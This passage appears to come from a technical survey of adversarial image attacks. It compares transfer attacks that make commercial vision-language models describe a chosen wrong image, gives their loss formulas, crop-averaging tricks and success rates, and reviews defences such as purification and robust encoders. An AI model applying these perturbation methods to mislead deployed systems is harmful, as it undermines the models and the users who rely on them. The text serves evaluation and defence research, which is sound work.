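The threshold can change which attack scores higher. On Claude 3.5, AnyAttack scored higher than M-Attack at a threshold of 0.3 (21.1% vs. 19.4%) but lower at 0.5 (4.6% vs. 5.5%).

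A threshold of 0.9 is probably too strict, since two accurate descriptions of the same picture can differ in their details. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports success rates at this threshold of only 3.8% on GPT-5.4 and 12.1% on Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 0.3% and 3.0% for M-Attack. A threshold of 0.5 best fits the ordinary meaning of a wrong description, because it requires the description to include the target's main subject.

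If the commercial model misdescribes the target image, the judge compares the attack's result with an incorrect reference description. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026), which introduced MPCAttack, recommends using existing image captions where available.

### The 2026 attacks and the newest targets

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a weakness in M-Attack's use of one crop per step. Even when two crops of the source image overlapped by 60%, the cosine similarity of their gradients was below 0.1, so successive steps followed nearly unrelated directions. The encoders divide each crop into a fixed grid of patches, so shifting the crop by a few pixels changes the content of every patch.

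Their version, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients of K crops. If each crop's gradient varies around the common direction with variance σ², and these variations have an average correlation of ρ between crops, the variance of the average is at most

σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) · ρσ²

With ρ = 0.1, ten crops reduce the variance to 19% of its original value. A hundred crops take ten times as much computation and reduce it only to 11%. Zhao and colleagues use ten crops and also add momentum, a fourth encoder and two extra images that resemble the target.

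The paper first appeared in February 2026, and a later revision tests much newer models. The table gives success rates in percent at a threshold of 0.3. The first three columns of figures are for 100 image pairs and the last two for 1,000.

| Target | V2, ε = 4/255 | V2, ε = 8/255 | V2, ε = 16/255 | V2, ε = 16/255, 1,000 pairs | M-Attack, ε = 16/255, 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 13 | 44 | 68 | 53 | 28 |
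| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 51 | 64 | 52 | 26 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19 | 49 | 58 | 61 | 32 |
| Grok 4.7 | 57 | 98 | 100 | 97 | 87 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20 | 69 | 94 | 88 | 72 |

On Claude Sonnet 5.5, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 97% of 100 pairs at 16/255.

Results from 100 pairs are not very stable. The main comparison in the paper gives 60% for GPT-6 Astra and 76% for GPT-6 Luna at 16/255, while the table above gives 68% and 58%. The rates from 1,000 pairs are more reliable, and lower for most targets.

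People can sometimes see perturbations of 16/255. Zhao and colleagues asked participants to pick out the altered images from a set in which half were altered. At 16/255, participants identified 42% of the altered images and wrongly flagged 2% of the originals. At 8/255, they identified 27% of the altered images and wrongly flagged 7% of the originals.

In 2025, M-Attack succeeded far more often against GPT-4o (95%) than against Claude 3.5 (29%). In Zhao and colleagues' main comparison, which used the same budget and threshold, the order was reversed, and M-Attack succeeded on 40% of images against GPT-6 Astra and 85% against Claude Sonnet 5.5. The judge also changed, from GPT-4o to GPT-6.1 Sol, but this is unlikely to explain large shifts in opposite directions. A success rate measured on one model version is therefore a poor guide to the rate on later versions.

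More reasoning has not protected the models. M-Attack-V2 succeeded against GPT-5 on 100%, 96% and 99% of images at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning takes place in text, after the encoder has processed the image. OpenAI's o3, which can zoom in on parts of an image, sometimes detected something odd but still described the target. Nie and colleagues found that more reasoning could even strengthen their attack.

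Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, match parts of the two images as well as the whole. Their attack, IAU-FOA, sorts the patches of each image into ten groups with similar features and pairs groups across the images. The loss for one encoder is

L = 1 − cos( f(x′), f(x_tar) ) + λ · Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ (1 − Sᵢⱼ)

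Sᵢⱼ is the similarity between group i of the altered image and group j of the target, Pᵢⱼ is the weight of that pair, and λ is 2. Some groups have no good counterpart. Suppose the best pairs for two groups have similarities of 0.8 and 0.3. An earlier version of the attack had to give each group the same total weight, so the poor match influenced the perturbation as much as the good one. IAU-FOA can shift the weights to, for example, 0.8 and 0.2. It also varies the brightness and colour balance of the altered image at each step.

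The next table shows Jia and colleagues' results in percent, for 1,000 image pairs at ε = 16/255 and the stricter threshold of 0.5. All four attacks used the same five surrogates.

| Attack | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 21.9 | 28.5 | 30.9 | 42.5 | 53.5 |
| M-Attack-V2 | 38.3 | 45.4 | 52.5 | 63.0 | 72.3 |
| MPCAttack | 39.0 | 45.3 | 67.3 | 62.1 | 72.4 |
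| IAU-FOA | 67.2 | 69.6 | 77.6 | 74.4 | 82.2 |

Jia and colleagues chose several of IAU-FOA's settings by trying them on these same commercial models, which may have helped it slightly. An August 2026 test is fairer because it used models that were not involved in choosing the settings. In that test, IAU-FOA averaged 66.7% on three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, compared with 45.2% for MPCAttack. Its lowest reported rate was 55.7%, on GPT-5.6 Luna.

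O-Attack, by Nie and colleagues, matches the target's image and captions across several late layers of the encoders. It also randomly switches off parts of the surrogates during the attack, so the perturbation cannot depend on any one of them. It succeeded on 77.2% of images against GPT-5.4, 81.6% against Claude 4.6 and 80.9% against Gemini 3.1. With the same three encoders, M-Attack reached 29.1%, 42.8% and 38.2%. O-Attack's rate on GPT-5.4 is ten points higher than IAU-FOA's, but M-Attack's rate on that model was also seven points higher in Nie and colleagues' study than in Jia and colleagues'. O-Attack and IAU-FOA therefore cannot be ranked from these figures.

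A newer version of a model is not necessarily harder to attack. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7.

### Undisclosed defences, purification and robust encoders

Companies seldom disclose whether or how they defend their models against altered images. A low success rate may come from a defence, an encoder that differs from CLIP, or the way the service resizes images. The GPT-6 results suggest that the choice of surrogates explains part of the difference. When Zhao and colleagues added two non-CLIP encoders to their CLIP models, success on the three GPT-6 models rose by 7 to 14 points.

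Tests with a known defence are easier to interpret. Zhao and colleagues passed M-Attack-V2's images through JPEG compression or DiffPure before sending them to three older commercial models. In DiffPure, t sets how much noise the defender adds and removes. The table gives success rates in percent at ε = 16/255. The first row comes from a separate test in the same paper.

| Preprocessing | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 |
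|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 67 | 97 |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 97 | 68 | 82 |
| DiffPure, t = 25 | 72 | 20 | 56 |
| DiffPure, t = 75 | 7 | 6 | 8 |

JPEG compression offers little protection. Strong purification stops nearly all the attacks, but Zhao and colleagues do not report how well the models describe ordinary images after the same treatment. They remark that DiffPure at t = 75 almost generates a new image, so it may well remove small text or other details that users ask about. Without a measurement on ordinary images, an operator cannot tell whether the protection justifies any loss of accuracy.

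The attacker in this test also did not account for purification. OPS got past DiffPure on most images in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. That was an untargeted attack on a classifier, but the result is a reason to test purified vision-language models against stronger attacks.

A defender who controls the model can replace its image encoder with a more robust one. *Robust CLIP* (2024) fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder on adversarial images without using any labels. Its method, FARE, solves

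min over θ of the average of [ max over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of ‖f_θ(x + δ) − f(x)‖² ]

where f is the original encoder, which stays fixed, and f_θ is the new one. This is adversarial training with the original embedding in place of a class label. The new encoder learns to give an altered image nearly the embedding that the original encoder gave the unaltered one. The language model was trained on the original embeddings, so the defender can swap in the new encoder without retraining it.

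Keeping the embeddings close to the originals is also meant to preserve performance on ordinary images, which *Robust CLIP* calls essential because most users will not give it up for robustness. In classification without task-specific training, FARE's encoders did better than earlier robust versions of CLIP on both ordinary and attacked images. The comparison is only between defended encoders, so it does not show that the defence preserves the original CLIP's performance.

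A robust encoder would probably weaken M-Attack and most of its successors, which make their perturbations on ordinary CLIP models. But the attacker could fine-tune a public CLIP model for robustness in the same way and use it as the surrogate. In Fenaux and colleagues' tests on classifiers, matching the surrogate to the target in this way made attacks on defended models much more successful.

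## Why published success rates differ

In tests by Zhao and colleagues, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 99% of images against GPT-4o, but on only 7% when the researchers first applied strong purification to the images. The attack, budget and target were the same, so purification must explain most of the drop. Differences between studies are seldom this easy to explain, because several conditions change at once.

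The table lists one result against a defended model from each of the eight preceding sections. All the attacks are untargeted except the last.

| Attack and defended target | Access to the target | Surrogate | Use of knowledge about the defence | ε | Inputs counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, adversarially trained MNIST network | Labels, to train the surrogate | Trained on the target's labels | None | 0.3 | All images | 1.31% |
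| AdvGAN, MNIST challenge network | None | Not stated | Training code was public | 0.3 | All images | 7.24% |
| CDTP, networks with ensemble adversarial training | None | Undefended Inception v3 | Stopped training early | 16/255 | All images, minus clean error | 33 to 39 points |
| DIM with TIM, IncRes-ens | None | Four undefended networks | Tuned on several defences | 16/255 | All images | 78.0% |
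| Square Attack, MNIST challenge network | Scores, up to a million queries per image | None | None | 0.3 | All images | 11.75% |
| OPS, adversarially trained ImageNet network | None | Undefended ResNet-50 | None | 16/255 | All images | 60.9% |
| VNI-FGSM, 66 defended CIFAR-10 models | None | Defended network | Matched the surrogate to the target | 8/255 | All images | 29.47% |
| M-Attack-V2 (targeted), GPT-4o behind DiffPure | None | CLIP encoders | None | 16/255 | All image pairs, similarity above 0.3 | 7% |

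The 7.24% error for AdvGAN is 100% minus its 92.76% accuracy figure. No two rows differ in only one condition, so the table can't show which attack is strongest. Comparisons within a single study are a better guide to each condition's effect.

### How each condition moves the rate

More access to the target network usually raises an attack's success rate, but the size of the increase varies widely. On the MNIST challenge network, the success rates of AdvGAN's entry and Square Attack differ by less than 5 percentage points, although AdvGAN sent no queries during the search and Square Attack sent up to a million per image. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the success rate was 18 percentage points higher for white-box attacks than for transfer attacks.

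In transfer attacks, the choice of surrogate can affect success rates as much as the attacker's level of access to the target. Replacing an undefended surrogate with a defended one almost doubled the error of defended CIFAR-10 models under VNI-FGSM. Suya and colleagues cite evidence that success can also fall sharply when the surrogate's training data no longer overlap with the target's.

Two studies that both attack "ResNet-50" may have used versions of the network that differ in how well they resist attacks. Wang and colleagues point out that torchvision, a widely used software library, now offers ResNets trained with stronger data augmentation, and that these resist attacks better than the older versions.

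Success rates are often far from proportional to the perturbation budget. Papernot and colleagues' network, trained against perturbations of 0.3, misclassified 1.31% of the surrogate's images at ε = 0.3 and 10.30% at ε = 0.4, so a budget one third larger gave almost eight times the rate. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on five recent commercial models, doubling the budget to 8/255 raised M-Attack-V2's success rate by more percentage points than doubling it again to 16/255.

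The budget can also change when the attacker saves the image. Wang and colleagues note that several studies test adversarial images as floating-point numbers, while real attackers usually have to send an image file. Saving to an 8-bit file rounds each pixel value by up to 0.5/255, which is about 3% of a budget of 16/255 but 12.5% of a budget of 4/255.

Targeted attacks must produce a chosen class, and this requirement lowers success rates most on defended models. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the attack L2T succeeded on 95.1% of images against the undefended VGG-16 when any error counted and on 80.5% when it was targeted. Against the adversarially trained network, the rates were 48.6% and 0.2%, even though the targeted version ran for 300 steps instead of ten. About 10 points of the 48.6% came from the attack, and the rest came from images the network misclassified without it.

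Whether a paper reports targeted or untargeted results depends partly on what the paper is meant to show. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues observe that attack papers usually report targeted results and defence papers untargeted ones, because targeted attacks are harder to achieve and untargeted attacks are harder to defend against. An untargeted success on ImageNet may also mean little, for example if the model mistakes a German shepherd for a Dobermann.

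Readers cannot always tell from a paper's definitions which inputs it counted. Wang and colleagues define a benign sample as an image that the network can classify correctly, but their formula for the success rate does not include this condition.

### OPS at two budgets

In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, OPS attacks crafted on undefended surrogates have a 60.9% success rate against an adversarially trained ImageNet network. In the study by Fenaux and colleagues, OPS raises the average error of defended ImageNet models only from 28.34% to 32.01%. The first study used a perturbation limit of ε = 16/255, and the second used 4/255.

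Both error rates under attack are measured on all images, so the clean error can be subtracted from them. The table uses the earlier estimate of 38.4% for the clean error of the benchmark's network.

| | At 16/255 | At 4/255 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error under attack (%) | 60.9 | 32.01 | 28.9 |
| Clean error (%) | about 38.4 | 28.34 | 10.1 |
| Rise in error (points) | 22.5 | 3.67 | 18.8 |
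| Share of correct images fooled (%) | 36.5 | 5.1 | 31.4 |

The difference in clean error accounts for about 10 of the 29 points between the two published error rates. Subtracting clean error narrows the gap in points but widens the ratio, because the first error rate is 1.9 times the second, while the first rise in error is 6.1 times the second. The last row again depends on the assumption that the attack corrected no mistakes.

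The remaining 18.8 points include the effect of the budget, but calculating that effect requires knowing how the rise in error grows with ε. If the rise were proportional to ε, four times the budget would turn 3.67 points into 14.7 and leave about 8 points for other causes. If it grew slightly faster, in proportion to ε^1.3, the budget would explain the whole difference. Success rates on other defended models have grown more slowly than that in some cases and much faster in others.

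Success rates also differ because papers use different surrogates and targets. Wang and colleagues attacked one network, using one ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 1,000 images. Fenaux and colleagues averaged over 17 defended models and used 5,000 images, with surrogates from the original papers or a default set. They found that a defended surrogate raised the error under OPS by another 3.1 points, which gives some idea of how much the choice of surrogate can matter at 4/255. Their average does not show how well OPS would work on the particular network in the benchmark.

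Separating these effects would require running OPS at both budgets against all the targets, with the same surrogates and the same number of transformed copies per step.

### Attacks designed for the defence

The attacker's knowledge of the defence can change the result more than any of these conditions. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 that claimed to resist white-box attackers but had no mathematical guarantee. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that follows from the design of the defence. They defeated six of these seven completely and the other partly, while staying within the perturbation limits in the original papers.

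One of their techniques deals with processing steps that have no useful derivative. Suppose a defence g changes the image slightly before the classifier f receives it. The attacker runs the whole system as usual, but computes the gradient as if g left the image alone:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

For example, a defender might round each pixel to the nearest tenth before using the three-pixel classifier with weights (2, −3, 1). Rounding removes a tiny change to the image (0.5, 0.3, 0.4), so the exact gradient is zero and FGSM leaves the image unchanged. The approximation leaves out the rounding and recovers the signs (−, +, −). With ε = 0.1, the attacker obtains (0.4, 0.4, 0.3), which rounding does not change and the model misclassifies.

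Against random defences, the attacker averages the gradient over several random versions at each step. One of the nine defences randomly switched off neurons, and its developers had tested it only with a single-step attack. Averaging ten gradients per step reduced its accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.031, or about 8/255.

Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues repeated the exercise with 13 newer defences and circumvented all of them. The table lists some defences from both studies, with the accuracy under attack originally claimed for each and its accuracy under the adaptive attack, in percent.

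| Defence | Original claim | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (pixels as strings of 0s and 1s) | 50 | 0 |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80 | 30 |
| Input transformations, strongest version | over 60 | 0 |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8 | 0 |
| PixelDefend (purification with a generative model) | 46 | 9 |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 50.0 | 0.16 |

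The result for random resizing and padding, the runner-up defence in the 2017 competition, holds even if an attack on an image counts as successful only when the model misclassifies the image all ten times. The attack also made the model output the chosen wrong class every time.

Adding another defence to adversarial training sometimes made the network less robust. Under the same evaluation, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept 47% accuracy, while one that combined adversarial training with thermometer encoding kept 30%. The encoding's developers had trained their network against a weak attack, which did not make it robust to a stronger one. The k-winners-take-all defence, which sets all but the largest outputs of a layer to zero, also left its network less robust than adversarial training alone.

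Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by their 2020 study. By then, the main problem was weak adaptive attacks. Many developers had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence, or had maximised a loss that was a poor measure of success. One defence combined four losses, only one of which strongly influenced the prediction. An attack on that loss, adjusted to avoid the defence's detector, reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 1%.

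Some of the original claims were implausible. One paper reported almost 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5. With that perturbation budget, an attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guess.

These studies do not show that nearly all defences fail. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas, not a random sample, and they accept that some of the techniques may still improve robustness. In the 2018 study, two defences did not obfuscate gradients. Both used adversarial training, and neither fell clearly below its claimed accuracy, although that was only 16% for one of them. The attackers in both studies had white-box access, so a transfer or query attacker might have had a much lower success rate.

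### Why an unaware attacker gives only a lower bound

Suppose an attacker who knows nothing about a defence fools 10% of the images that the model had classified correctly. At least 10% of these images then have adversarial examples within the budget. The true share may be much higher, because the attack may simply have failed to find the others:

success of an unaware attacker ≤ success of the best attacker ≤ share of images with an adversarial example

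The error rate of thermometer encoding with adversarial training depended heavily on the attack. The developers' white-box attack caused errors on 20% of images. Adversarial images transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network raised the error rate to 33%, which was a sign of gradient masking. An adaptive attack raised it to 70%, and a stronger attack might raise it further.

AdvGAN's low success rates against defended models are lower bounds on what the strongest attack could achieve, since Xiao and colleagues trained the generator on undefended networks. Its failure on most of the images is therefore weak evidence that the defences are strong. Only a mathematical guarantee, such as the one randomised smoothing provides, puts an upper limit on the success rate of every attack within the perturbation budget.

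Athalye and colleagues recommend using the most successful attack for each image, rather than the single attack with the best average, to get closer to the true share of vulnerable images. If one attack succeeds on images 1 to 3 out of ten and another succeeds on images 4 and 5, the best single attack has a 30% success rate, but 50% of the images are vulnerable. The per-image method suits an evaluation of the defence, but it overstates the danger from an attacker who can't query the target and has one attempt per image, because this attacker doesn't know which attack to use on which image.

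Researchers also disagree about how much access a test should give the attacker. Athalye and colleagues argue that a convincing test should provide at least the architecture, the training algorithm and query access. Fenaux and colleagues consider transfer attacks the most realistic threat, because operators can keep their parameters secret and limit queries. Testing only transfer attacks is reasonable for an operator who enforces such limits, but it does not show that the model is robust in general.

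### Fairer comparisons between black-box attacks

Suya and colleagues recommend first comparing attacks under the same assumptions about access. In some papers, the new attack had more information than the older attacks it was compared with. When Suya and colleagues added surrogate models to one of these older attacks, a query-based one, the newer attack was no longer better.

Suya and colleagues also recommend comparing transfer attacks by run time. Most studies run every attack for the same number of steps, but the time per step varies greatly. MI-FGSM can take a hundred steps or more in the time OPS needs for one. They found that some attacks achieved higher success rates when the time saved was used for more steps.

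Run time depends on the hardware and the quality of the code, so results from different laboratories would still be hard to compare. A count of gradients would avoid this problem. For attacks such as AdvGAN, either measure is incomplete unless it includes training. Run time also matters less to a defender. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence is not more robust just because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. Run time is therefore a fair basis for ranking attacks, but a poor reason to stop testing a defence early.

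Suya and colleagues also call for harder and more varied tasks, studies of how the amount of available data affects an attack, and better ways to choose the most promising candidate when an attacker can submit only one image. Their survey covers image classifiers and papers up to 2023, so it does not address attacks on vision-language models, where the choice of judge and threshold also makes success rates differ.

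### Estimating the risk from unknown surrogates

An operator cannot test every surrogate that an attacker might use. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, propose testing a small selection chosen by centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two networks represent the same images. They propose this partly because laws such as the EU's AI Act increasingly require companies to show that their systems are secure.

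For each network, the operator makes a table of how similar its internal responses to every pair of images are. After centring both tables so that their rows and columns average zero, the operator computes

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / ( ‖K‖ · ‖L‖ )

K and L are the centred tables, and ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The formula gives the cosine similarity of the two tables, which is 1 if both networks group the images in the same way and 0 if the groupings are unrelated.

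The proposed test has four steps:

1. The operator computes the CKA between the target and a range of possible surrogates.
2. The operator chooses at least one surrogate with a high similarity, for instance 0.55 or more, and at least one with a low similarity, for instance 0.35 or less.
3. The operator crafts adversarial examples on each surrogate and sends them to the target.
4. The operator uses regression to estimate the overall risk from the results.

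The suggested limits come from earlier measurements in which most convolutional networks had a similarity between 0.32 and 0.57. Cox and Bunzel recommend at least three surrogates in total, preferably five or more. They include dissimilar surrogates because these may reveal adversarial examples that similar ones would miss.

The proposal has not yet been shown to work. Cox and Bunzel report no experiment of their own and do not specify the regression. Even five surrogates would give the regression very few data points, particularly if they all lie near the two ends of the similarity range. The limits also might not suit vision transformers.

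CKA may also miss the differences that matter most. Fenaux and colleagues found that transfer to a defended target depends strongly on whether the surrogate is defended too. Choosing surrogates only by similarity might leave out defended ones and so underestimate the risk. An operator could easily avoid this by adding a defended surrogate.

Cox and Bunzel concede that testing every possible surrogate and attack is infeasible because there are too many, which is enough to justify sampling. They also cite a proof that a certain problem of training a classifier on data with outliers is computationally hard, but this is weak support because testing a finished model against altered inputs is a different task. The result of sampling would still be an estimate for the surrogates and attacks tested, and a more suitable surrogate could achieve a higher success rate.

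### What a reported rate needs

A reader can interpret a success rate only if the study reports:

- **The target:** its exact weights, training data and defence, including any processing of the input.
- **The attacker's access:** when the attacker had gradients, how many queries were allowed in training and per image, and whether they returned scores or labels.
- **The surrogates:** their architectures, whether they were defended, and how far their training data overlapped with the target's.
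- **Knowledge of the defence:** whether the attacker designed the attack for it or tuned any settings on the target.
- **The budget:** the measure of distance, ε, and whether the researchers saved the images as ordinary files before testing them.
- **The goal:** targeted or untargeted, and for descriptions of images, the judge and the threshold.
- **The inputs:** how many images the study used, which ones it counted, and the clean error. With 1,000 images, a rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way. With 100 images, it is about 10.
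- **Changes in both directions:** how many correct answers became wrong and how many wrong answers became correct.
- **The cost:** gradients or run time per image, any training beforehand, and the number of restarts.
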